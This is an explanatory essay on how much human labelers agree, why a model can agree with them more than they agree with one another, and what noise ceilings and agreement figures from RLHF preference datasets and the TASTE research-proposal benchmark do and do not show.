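# What Is Left to Learn When a Model Agrees with Its Labelers More Than They Agree with One Another

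## What do human labels and agreement between labelers measure?

Many machine learning models learn from human labels, which are judgements such as whether a comment is rude, where a tumor is on a scan, or which of two chatbot answers is better. A labeler is anyone who makes these judgements, and sometimes a model does so in place of a person. Developers use labels to train a model and then to grade it, by counting how often its answers match a labeler's. In both uses, the label is a measurement. For some tasks it measures ground truth, the answer that is actually correct, such as whether a scan shows a tumor. For others, such as judging which of two poems is better, there may be no single correct answer to measure.

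Labelers often disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic dialects, describes the traditional approach as assuming that every example has one correct label, treating disagreement as noise, and removing it by combining the labels. Researchers increasingly doubt that assumption. In natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement persists as more people give their judgement, so noise alone cannot explain it.

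### From labels to a trained model

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label. Training adjusts the classifier to lower its loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the label a person chose. The usual loss is cross-entropy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses it for answers that are either right or wrong. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the model's probability that the answer is right, the loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

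Suppose three of four labelers call a comment rude. A classifier that gives "rude" a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.16 over the four labels, mostly because of the one dissenting label. A probability of 0.75 gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.56. Training on individual labels therefore moves the classifier's probabilities toward the proportion of people who choose each label. If the developers keep only the majority label, "rude", the data no longer records the disagreement, and the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1.

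Chatbot answers rarely come with a list of possible labels, so developers ask for comparisons. As Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A reward model turns these comparisons into scores: it takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, which links scores to choices:

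P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.9, the gap is 1.1 and the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is σ(1.1), or about 75%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.9 also give about 75%. Training minimizes −log of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. With a gap of 1.1, this loss is 0.29 if the labeler picked A and 1.39 if the labeler picked B.

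The gap doesn't show why labelers disagreed. If three quarters of them choose A, the gap that best fits that pair on its own is about 1.1. This is true whether A is plainly better and a quarter of labelers clicked carelessly, or A is slightly longer and a quarter of them like short answers. The formula has no term that separates these cases.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Lambert traces the canonical recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect comparisons between responses and train a reward model on them; for InstructGPT, this stage used 33,000 prompts. The language model then writes responses to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each response in place of the labelers. A reinforcement learning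 algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The algorithm maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Developers need a restraint like this because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". The labels are also relative, because a labeler chooses the better of two responses on the screen, and both may be wrong.

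### Agreement, kappa and vote share

Agreement is the chance that two labelers drawn at random give the same example the same label. Take two labelers, A and B, who each judge the same 100 comments:

| | B: rude | B: not rude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rude | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A: not rude | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They match on 30 + 50 comments, so their agreement is 80%. Some of those matches would have happened anyway. If each labeler had kept the same overall rate of "rude" but scattered the marks at random, they would have matched on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of comments. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

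κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. These two labelers, who agree on four items in five, fall just short of acceptable by that rule.

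When a label is rare, kappa can be near zero even though labelers agree on almost every example. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two experts tagged examples by the kind of reasoning each one required. On one rarely used tag, they agreed 98.99% of the time, with a kappa of nearly zero. For example, suppose two people each apply a tag to 5 examples out of 1,000 and never to the same one. They match on the 990 examples that neither of them tagged, which is almost exactly as many matches as chance predicts.

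Kappa is useful for judging whether a labeling task works, but it depends on both how often labelers match and how common each label is. A model's score usually counts only matches, so the fair comparison is with the labelers' raw agreement rather than their kappa.

Both figures depend on the vote share, which is the fraction of all possible labelers who would choose a given label for an example. If there are two possible labels and one has a vote share of v, two random labelers agree with probability v² + (1 − v)², because they agree when both choose that label or both choose the other. A vote share of 0.9 gives 82% agreement, 0.75 gives 62.5%, and an even split gives 50%.

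Agreement over a whole dataset is the average of these values, so different datasets can have the same agreement. An agreement of 62.5% could mean that every example splits labelers 75 to 25, or that a quarter of the examples are unanimous and the rest split labelers evenly. Distinguishing these datasets requires several labels per example, and even then the estimates of each example's split are rough. When labelers as a whole divide 60 to 40 on an example, a sample of four will split three to one in favor of the larger side about 35% of the time.

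### Random error, shared error and difference of view

Random errors are slips that labelers make independently of one another. For example, a tired labeler might click "not rude" on a comment full of insults, while the next labeler gets that comment right and slips on a different one. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes such disagreement to momentary inattention or fatigue. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random errors as those that do not push labels consistently in any direction. This makes them fairly harmless, since they average out with enough labelers.

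Shared error is a mistake that most labelers make on the same examples, so it is unusual in this group because it mostly produces agreement. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* gives the example that most people believe Los Angeles lies west of Reno, Nevada, when it lies east. Asking a thousand more people would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, describe a version that comes from the instructions. Labelers who take "student engagement" to mean raising hands will agree closely with one another, but they will all miss the student who is following in silence. A possible example in preference data, listed by Lambert, is a taste for flattery, where labelers prefer a response that echoes the user's beliefs even when it is less truthful.

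A difference of view is a disagreement that arises because labelers want or value different things, not because one of them made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in two datasets of chatbot comparisons. One prompt was a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response was 356 words of factors to consider, and the other was a 53-word answer that it depends on the person's taste. A labeler can reasonably prefer either. Zhang and colleagues found that factors like length, complexity or a vague prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Mistakes in the responses, which labelers can overlook or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

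It isn't always clear why labelers disagree. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labeling projects. They distinguish subjectivity from instructions that leave the label undetermined and from examples that don't contain enough information for anyone to decide. Vague instructions can produce disagreements that look just like a clash of values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These labelers may not disagree about anything, because they are answering different questions. Clarifying the question would fix that, but it wouldn't resolve a real difference of values.

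Asking a labeler the same question again helps separate some of these cases. A labeler whose answer changes from one week to the next was probably guessing or made a mistake, while two labelers who disagree and each keep their answer probably hold different views. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, report such a test.

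A labeler who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will still pass this check, as will everyone who is sure about Los Angeles. Inconsistency can also be more harmful than random error. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent labelers from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency shifts ratings in a particular direction, though some of the change could also come from removing people who held different views.

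*Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies sources of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task or the labeler. It also marks each source as systematic or random, a distinction that matters for training because models can learn only systematic variation. A model can learn a mistake that most people make on the same kind of example, or a preference that a particular group holds, but it can't predict which comment a tired person will misread.

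### Agreement and correctness are different quantities

In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it is correct. Agreement between labelers is evidence about reliability, but Harvey and colleagues argue that labelers can agree while misreading a concept in the same way. Most of the people they interviewed who managed labeling projects still aimed for high agreement, partly because outsiders expect it.

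How much labelers agree can be very different from how accurate they are. Labelers who follow the same faulty rule exactly will agree on every example, even if the rule gives the right answer on only 60% of them. Conversely, when people guess the weight of an ox, their guesses vary widely, but the average is closer to the true weight than most of the individual guesses.

The same can happen with a binary label. If labelers each have a 70% chance of being right on every example, independently of one another, any two of them match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but the majority of a large crowd will be right on nearly every example. If each labeler instead has a 30% chance of being right, two of them still match 58% of the time, but the majority will be wrong on nearly every example. Telling the two crowds apart therefore requires knowing the correct answers to at least some of the examples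 from another source.

Researchers have often treated agreement between labelers as a limit on what a model can achieve. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of that belief in natural language processing. They found several papers that stated it but none that cited a source. They also collected results for 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between their labelers, with a median score of 0.84 against a median agreement of 0.75. The comparison is loose, since most of the scores were F1, which combines false alarms and misses, and agreement was measured in various ways. Still, 20 systems are enough to put the limit in doubt.

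A model that agrees with its labelers more than they agree with one another may have stopped reproducing their random mistakes, which would put it closer to the ground truth than a typical labeler. Or it may have learned to repeat their shared errors more consistently than any one of them does. On a matter of taste, it may have learned the majority's preference. Its score against the labels and its reward in RLHF can rise in all three cases, so we can't tell from either one what the model is being rewarded for.

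## Can a model agree with people more than they agree with one another?

Yes, and it takes no special skill. If 75% of labelers would call a comment rude, two labelers chosen at random agree only 62.5% of the time, but a model that always answers "rude" agrees with a random labeler 75% of the time. Two labelers agree less often because both of their answers vary, while the model's answer is fixed.

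### How far the noise ceiling lies above agreement

The noise ceiling is the highest score any model can expect against a fresh label, meaning one new labeler's answer. Take an example with two possible labels, and let q be the vote share of one of them. A model that sees only the example can do no better than give the more popular label, which matches a fresh label with probability max(q, 1 − q). Writing E for the average over the dataset, agreement A and the ceiling C are:

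A = E[q² + (1 − q)²]

C = E[max(q, 1 − q)]

To compare A and C, let m be the larger of the two vote shares on an example, which is at least one half. Two labelers agree on that example with probability m × m + (1 − m) × (1 − m). Replacing the last factor, 1 − m, with m never lowers this sum and gives m × m + (1 − m) × m = m. Agreement between labelers is at most m on every example, so A ≤ C for the dataset. The two are equal only if the labelers are unanimous or evenly split on every example.

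There is also a limit in the other direction. Agreement on one example equals (1 + (2m − 1)²) / 2, so the average of (2m − 1)² is 2A − 1. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so (2C − 1)² ≤ 2A − 1. Rearranging gives the full range:

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling reaches the top of this range when every example has the same majority share. Here are two datasets with the same agreement and different ceilings:

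| Dataset | Agreement | Ceiling against one fresh label |
|---|---|---|
| Every example splits labelers 85.4 to 14.6 | 75% | 85.4% |
| Half the examples are unanimous, half are coin flips | 75% | 75% |

In the dataset with coin flips, a model can't agree with labelers more often than they agree with one another. Labelers already agree on the unanimous examples, and no model can predict the others better than chance. A 75% agreement rate among labelers isn't enough to tell whether a model could score ten points higher than that or no higher.

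Three labels per example are not enough to tell the two datasets apart. In both, three labelers are unanimous on 62.5% of examples and split two to one on the other 37.5%. A fourth label starts to show the difference, because four labelers split two to two on about 9% of examples in the first row of the table and 19% in the second.

### The belief that agreement is the limit

The 20 systems that Boguslav and Cohen found scoring above the agreement between labelers came from only six papers. One paper's task was to detect lies in recordings of real trials. People did barely better than chance, with kappas between 0.01 and 0.20, and a decision tree did significantly better. Another's was to find misplaced stress in German words spoken by French speakers. Some of the researchers who got such results blamed them on unclear guidelines or poor labelers.

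It's easy to see why the belief lasted, because the published results looked the way they would if agreement were a real limit. Models usually scored below agreement. Among the systems in Boguslav and Cohen's collection that did not beat agreement, the median score was 0.59 and the median agreement was 0.76. Scores also tended to rise with agreement, both in those systems and in the 20 that beat it.

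*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) lists papers, university lectures and textbook slides that still stated the belief years later. It also reports that researchers collected SimLex-999, a set of human judgements about how similar words are, partly because models had already reached the level of inter-annotator agreement on older sets. If that level isn't the limit, researchers could still have used the older sets to tell better models from worse ones.

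Richie and colleagues tested the belief directly by simulating labelers, which let them control how the labelers disagreed. In their simplest simulation, each example is a number x drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and a labeler marks it positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Two such labelers each label half of the 1,000 training examples, and both label the same 100 test examples. A logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as the labelers' rule, learns from the training labels. Over 100 repetitions, kappa averaged 0.16 between the two labelers and about 0.35 between the model and the labelers.

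This result falls within the bounds. The two labels are equally common in this simulation, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa equals 2A − 1. The model's best possible kappa then lies between the labelers' kappa, 0.16, and its square root, 0.40.

The two simulated labelers follow the same rule, so they could also be one person labeling the test examples twice. A model can therefore match a person's answers better than that person matches their own earlier answers.

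Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the labelers different thresholds for "positive", made them more consistent, and hid from the model a variable the labelers were using. In half the settings they also made the model choose its label at random in proportion to its probabilities, instead of always giving the most probable one. The model agreed with the labelers more than they agreed with one another in 46 of the 54 settings, including 26 of the 27 in which it gave its most probable label.

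The model's lead grew when the labelers had different thresholds, a simple kind of difference of view. The model's threshold fell between the two labelers' thresholds, so it was closer to each of them than they were to each other. In the setting that Richie and colleagues considered realistic, the labelers had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the model lacked some of their information. It still agreed with the labelers more than they agreed with each other.

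Simulations like these are more useful for showing what stops a model from beating agreement than for showing that it can, which the algebra already guaranteed. In all eight losses, the model lacked a variable that the labelers used, and in seven of them it was also answering at random. Richie and colleagues suspect that models of text were missing this much information for decades, which would explain why so few of them beat agreement.

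### Ratings, averages and majority votes

When people give ratings on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation instead of a match rate. Classical test theory, the standard framework in educational testing, treats a rating as X = T + e. Here T is the average rating that the whole population of raters would give, and e is one rater's random error. The reliability of a single rater, ρ, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from T:

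ρ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

Two raters have only T in common, so their ratings correlate at ρ. A model that outputs T exactly has no error of its own, so it correlates with either rater at √ρ. This is the highest correlation a model can reach, and it is never below ρ because ρ is between 0 and 1. If two raters correlate at 0.49, for example, the best possible model correlates with either of them at 0.70.

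Averaging several raters cancels some of their random error, so it raises the ceiling. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of k raters has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), and the ceiling is the square root of that reliability.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives ceilings of this kind for models that grade essays. Graders' scores are usually compared with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones and behaves much like a correlation. On one essay question in a widely used benchmark, the kappa between two human graders was 0.721. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.838 for the average of two graders, which implies a ceiling of 0.915. Two models had kappas of 0.803 and 0.856 with the graders' combined score, so both were above the graders' agreement with each other but still below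 the ceiling.

The gap is wider where graders are noisier. On a set of essays by English learners, agreement between graders averaged 0.501, the better of two models averaged 0.685, and the ceiling was 0.816. The comparison is approximate because that model's developers split the essays into training and test sets differently.

Some researchers still use agreement as the limit in a less obvious form. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tests whether models can predict how images make people feel. It splits the raters into two halves, correlates the halves' average ratings, and treats that correlation as the highest score a model can reach. For arousal, meaning how stirring an image is, the correlation was 0.69 on one set of images. By the formulas above, the average of all the raters then has a reliability of 0.82, and a model could reach a correlation of 0.90 with that average. The model tested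 on arousal therefore had even more room to improve than the paper suggests.

A model's score can also change a great deal when only the reference changes. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predictions with people's ratings of how safe they would feel in 494 street scenes in Huddersfield, England. The predictions correlated at 0.125 with individual ratings and at 0.262 with each scene's average rating. The ceiling also rises as more ratings are averaged, from an estimated 0.366 for a single rating to 0.737 for 7.4 ratings, the average number collected per scene, and 0.870 for twenty.

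A majority vote has the same effect on two-way labels. If every example splits labelers 85.4 to 14.6, the majority of three labelers is the more popular label 94.2% of the time, so the ceiling rises from 85.4% to 94.2%. With more labelers it approaches 100%. In the dataset of unanimous examples and coin flips, the ceiling stays at 75%, because the majority of three coin flips is equally likely to be either label.

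People, too, match a majority better than they match one another. In the 85.4 to 14.6 dataset, a new labeler agrees with the majority of three others 81% of the time, but with one other labeler only 75% of the time. A model scored against a majority should therefore be compared with a person scored against a majority. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates this human benchmark by comparing each rater with the consensus of the rest, and reports it separately from the higher ceiling for an ideal model. Including a rater's own judgements in the consensus would inflate their agreement with it. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) therefore uses the average that includes a person's own judgements only as an upper estimate of the ceiling, and the average without them as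 a lower estimate.

### Recent models measured against people

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) had a vision-language model score how well generated images matched a description, from 0 to 2. Four people scored 168 of the images to check the model. Pairs of people gave the same score 57.6% of the time, with an average weighted kappa of 0.531. The model matched the majority of the four people 67.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.729, which was higher than for any pair of people.

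Most of that lead came from the reference used for comparison. The judge's kappas with each person separately were between 0.532 and 0.581, only slightly above the human average. A fairer comparison uses average scores. The judge correlated at 0.698 with the average of all four people, while each person correlated at between 0.587 and 0.657 with the average of the other three. The judge therefore agreed with people more than they agreed with one another, but not by much. If people correlate with one another at about 0.53, the highest correlation a model could reach with the average of four is roughly 0.9.

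In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried to correct a model's score for noise in the labels. They had travel experts compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries, three experts per pair, and each expert could choose either itinerary or neither. Two experts agreed 71.69% of the time. The automatic scorer chose the same itinerary as the experts' majority 60.29% of the time. Using a formula that assumes every pair is equally hard, Qu and colleagues calculated a human ceiling of 83.9%. They then adjusted the scorer's 60.29% to 68.9%, or 82.1% of the ceiling.

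That formula is the three-label version of the upper bound derived above, so 83.9% is the highest ceiling that the experts' agreement allows. The lowest is 71.69%. Qu and colleagues checked their assumption by predicting how often all three experts would agree, and their prediction of about 59% was very close to the observed rate. But a dataset where 48% of pairs are unanimous, 39% split experts evenly between two answers and 13% split them evenly among three would produce the same figures and have the lowest ceiling. The adjusted figure of 68.9% is probably also too high, because the formula is for agreement with one expert, while the 60.29% came from comparisons with a majority, which is a less noisy reference.

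### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

With several labels per example, researchers can estimate the ceiling directly. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) take the smaller vote share on each example and average it over the dataset. This gives the lowest expected error rate any model can achieve, and subtracting it from 100% gives the ceiling.

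This method overestimates the ceiling because small samples make labelers look more unanimous than they are. When labelers as a whole are evenly split, three of them will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the smaller share averages 25% instead of 50%. With three labels per example, the method would give a ceiling of 87.5% for both datasets with 75% agreement, which is higher than that level of agreement allows.

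Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the bias is always in this direction, so the ceiling looks too high on average. Adding labels shrinks the bias quickly for examples with a clear majority and slowly for examples near an even split.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studied GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels with an average of 3.41 labels per text. Several of its estimates use entropy, a measure of how evenly labels are spread across the possible answers, which also comes out too low when there are few labels. With emotions grouped into seven classes, the lowest achievable error was 25.8% by the simplest estimate and 39.1% by one that corrects for small samples. A standard classifier made errors on 38.8% of texts. A better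 model could remove a third of those errors according to the simplest estimate, but none according to the corrected one.

Inoshita concludes only what all the estimates support, which is that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors come from variation in the labels and no model could avoid them. Any claim that a model has reached the ceiling on data like this depends heavily on the choice of estimator.

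### Below agreement, between agreement and the ceiling, and above the ceiling

A model's score against labels can fall into three zones.

**Below agreement**, the model matches a labeler less well than another labeler would. It may lack information that people use, or it may not have learned the task well. Most of the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected fell in this range.

**Between agreement and the ceiling**, the model gives the popular answer more reliably than a single person does. The essay graders and Xu and colleagues' image judge score in this range. You can't tell from the score alone whether a model got there by avoiding random errors or by repeating errors that people share.

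**Above the ceiling**, the model matches the labels better than anything in the examples could explain. This can happen by luck on a small test set, or because the ceiling was estimated badly. Ushio and colleagues report that an image classifier's error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was lower than the estimated minimum. The classifier was scored against the original labels, most of which were assigned before the photographs were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The minimum was estimated from the labels of people who saw only the shrunken versions, which are harder to label.

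If the ceiling is right and the test set is large, the model must have information about the particular labels in the test set. There are three ways for it to get this:

- **Leakage.** The test labels, or copies of them, were in the training data.
- **Knowledge of who labeled.** If half of labelers always call a joke offensive and the other half never do, no model can expect to beat 50% from the joke alone, but one that knows who is answering can reach 100%. In practice the gain may be smaller. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested models that predict individual labelers, and they did worse on labelers who often disagreed with the others, for whom knowing the person should matter most.
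- **Fitting the test labels' errors.** Developers who try many models on one test set and keep the highest scorer are partly selecting for lucky matches with its mistakes.

None of these makes a model better at the task, so Inoshita treats a score above the ceiling as a warning of a measurement problem, not as evidence of superhuman performance.

### A ceiling on matching labels is not a ceiling on being right

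The derivation uses only vote shares, not correct answers, so a limit based on correctness can be different. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking, and estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct. A model that was always right would score 97.1%, and a higher score would mean agreeing with some of the mistakes. If those mistakes are shared errors, a model can learn them from the training labels and score above 97.1% without leakage. The estimate is rough, since it comes from one listener checking 197 clips, and the best model scored only 86.13%.

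Shared errors can put even a perfect model in the lowest zone. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. All labelers answer 80 of them correctly, but 90% of labelers get each of the other 20 wrong. Two labelers then agree 96.4% of the time, and the ceiling is 98%. A model that always gives the most popular answer reaches that ceiling but is right on only 80 questions. A model that is right on all 100 scores 82%, well below the agreement between labelers, so choosing between the two models by score would favor the less accurate one.

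## How much do people agree in the preference data that trains language models?

In two early RLHF projects, two people choosing the better of two responses made the same choice about 72% to 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On harder judgements, such as which of two research proposals is better, agreement can fall close to 50%. Each figure depends heavily on who made the comparisons, what they compared, and which comparisons the researchers left out.

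### Published agreement figures

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports the lowest early figures. Its labelers picked the best of four texts. A labeler and one of the paper's authors made the same choice 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% on a summarization task. Two authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a mismatch in this early work between what the researchers wanted and what their labelers chose.

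Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to prevent that mismatch by giving labelers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a way to ask questions. The labelers chose the better of two summaries. On summaries from one early model, a labeler and a researcher agreed 77% of the time (±2 points) and two researchers agreed 73% of the time (±4 points), so the difference may be chance. Even if it is real, it may only mean that the labelers were more consistent than the researchers, not that they had better judgement.

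*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They had passed a screening test that, among other things, favored people who agreed with the researchers. A separate group from the same vendors took no such test and agreed 77.3% of the time. The groups may have judged different comparisons, so this doesn't show that screening lowers agreement, but it's a reason not to assume that screened labelers will agree more.

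A much harder task appears in Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, who asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals.

| Source | People compared | Choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Author and labeler | Best of four texts | 38% to 44% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two authors | Best of four texts | about 60% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeler and researcher | Better of two summaries, ties removed | 77% |
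| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | Better of two summaries, ties removed | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers | Better of two summaries | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened labelers | Responses to varied prompts | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two unscreened labelers | Responses to varied prompts | 77.3% |
| Baig and colleagues | Two researchers, before discussion | Better of two proposals | 53% |
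| Baig and colleagues | Confident researcher and an outsider, after discussion | Better of two proposals | 68% |
| Baig and colleagues | Confident researcher and outsiders, after filtering | Better of two proposals | 77% |

### Which of these numbers are comparable?

The four-way figures look poor only because there were more ways to disagree. Two people picking at random among four texts would agree 25% of the time. If the options are equally popular, correcting for chance, as kappa does, converts the 60% agreement between the Ziegler paper's authors to 0.47 and the 73% between Stiennon's researchers to 0.46, so the two groups agreed about equally well.

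Ties cause a similar problem. Stiennon and colleagues dropped every comparison in which either person had no preference, which probably removed many close calls. Qu and colleagues let their travel experts choose neither itinerary and included those answers when measuring agreement.

Agreement can depend more on which examples are labeled than on who labels them. Stiennon's researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when a person had written one and a model the other. Agreement in a dataset can therefore fall as models improve, just because the two responses become harder to tell apart. On comparisons they had discussed, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time.

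Instructions can also change between training and testing. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A careful labeler comparing the same two responses could therefore choose differently under each instruction. A reward model that learned the training labels perfectly would then score lower in the evaluation because its labels were made under the earlier instruction.

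Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of comparisons in which it scores the labeler's choice higher. If labelers agree 72.6% of the time, the ceiling against one fresh label lies somewhere between 72.6% and 83.6%. A reward model with 80% accuracy on such data would agree with labelers more often than they agree with one another, but it could still have room to improve or already be above the ceiling. Testing against a majority also raises scores. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced one labeler's choice with the majority of three, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

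### TASTE: agreement about research proposals

Baig and colleagues wanted to know whether models can judge which AI safety research is worth doing. That question has no answer key, so they scored models by agreement with experienced researchers.

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have motivated these proposals, and they added some others. The model then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals, with four of them assigned to each one. These four scored the proposal from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence, spending about six minutes per proposal. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The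 two pairs didn't talk to each other, so each could serve as a check on the other.

Researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% of the time after them. Agreement rose only among judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. The discussions therefore shouldn't be credited with the 15-point difference between the 53% for all judgements before them and the 68% for confident judgements after them. Even the rise among confident judgements could easily be chance, because the two figures rest on only 76 and 65 comparisons.

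Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers agreed with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Most pairs combined proposals written for different questions, so often no other researcher had scored both. In those cases, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

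Neither figure is a noise ceiling, because a model that learned what confident researchers prefer could exceed both. The label comes from a researcher who was confident and saw a large difference, while the outsider may have been unsure.

No model has come close. The best of 19, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst matched them 41% of the time. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If 19 models guessed at random, independently of one another, the best would reach 60% about half the time.

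Still, Fable 5 probably wasn't guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by the same amount in a separate test where it scored one proposal at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it reached 69%. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, the model got only four or five of the other 18 pairs right, well below chance. Both proposals in those pairs answered the same question, and models tended to favor whichever answered it better, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

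Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The comparison with people is uneven, though, because the human labels reflect a discussion and a filter for confidence, while each model answered alone on every pair. Before discussion or filtering, the researchers were close to chance.

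The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and an experiment could settle many of those. Only 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, the clearest case of a difference of view. The rest involved confusing text, uncertainty about the role of the question, or other causes.

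*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests a related skill by results instead of agreement. A model designs experiments on a fixed research problem, and its score depends on how much computing it needs to match the best human expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't conflict with the TASTE results, because designing experiments is different from choosing between proposals and Baig and colleagues didn't test that model on TASTE. But it makes it risky to treat a low TASTE score as evidence of poor research ability in general.

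### What filtering for agreement selects

Filtering a dataset can raise agreement even if the labelers' judgment doesn't improve. Suppose labelers split 95 to 5 on half the comparisons, which are easy, and 60 to 40 on the other half, which are contested. Two labelers agree 71% of the time overall. If the developers keep only the comparisons on which three labelers are unanimous, three quarters of what remains is easy, and two new labelers agree on it 81% of the time. The noise ceiling rises from 77.5% to 86%. The same reward model would also be more accurate on the filtered data.

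In TASTE, requiring a gap of two points raised agreement from 64% to 79% on pairs from different questions, but it also removed about five of every six pairs. This is reasonable for a test that needs clear answers, but the resulting 77% does not apply to proposals in general, on which the same researchers barely agreed.

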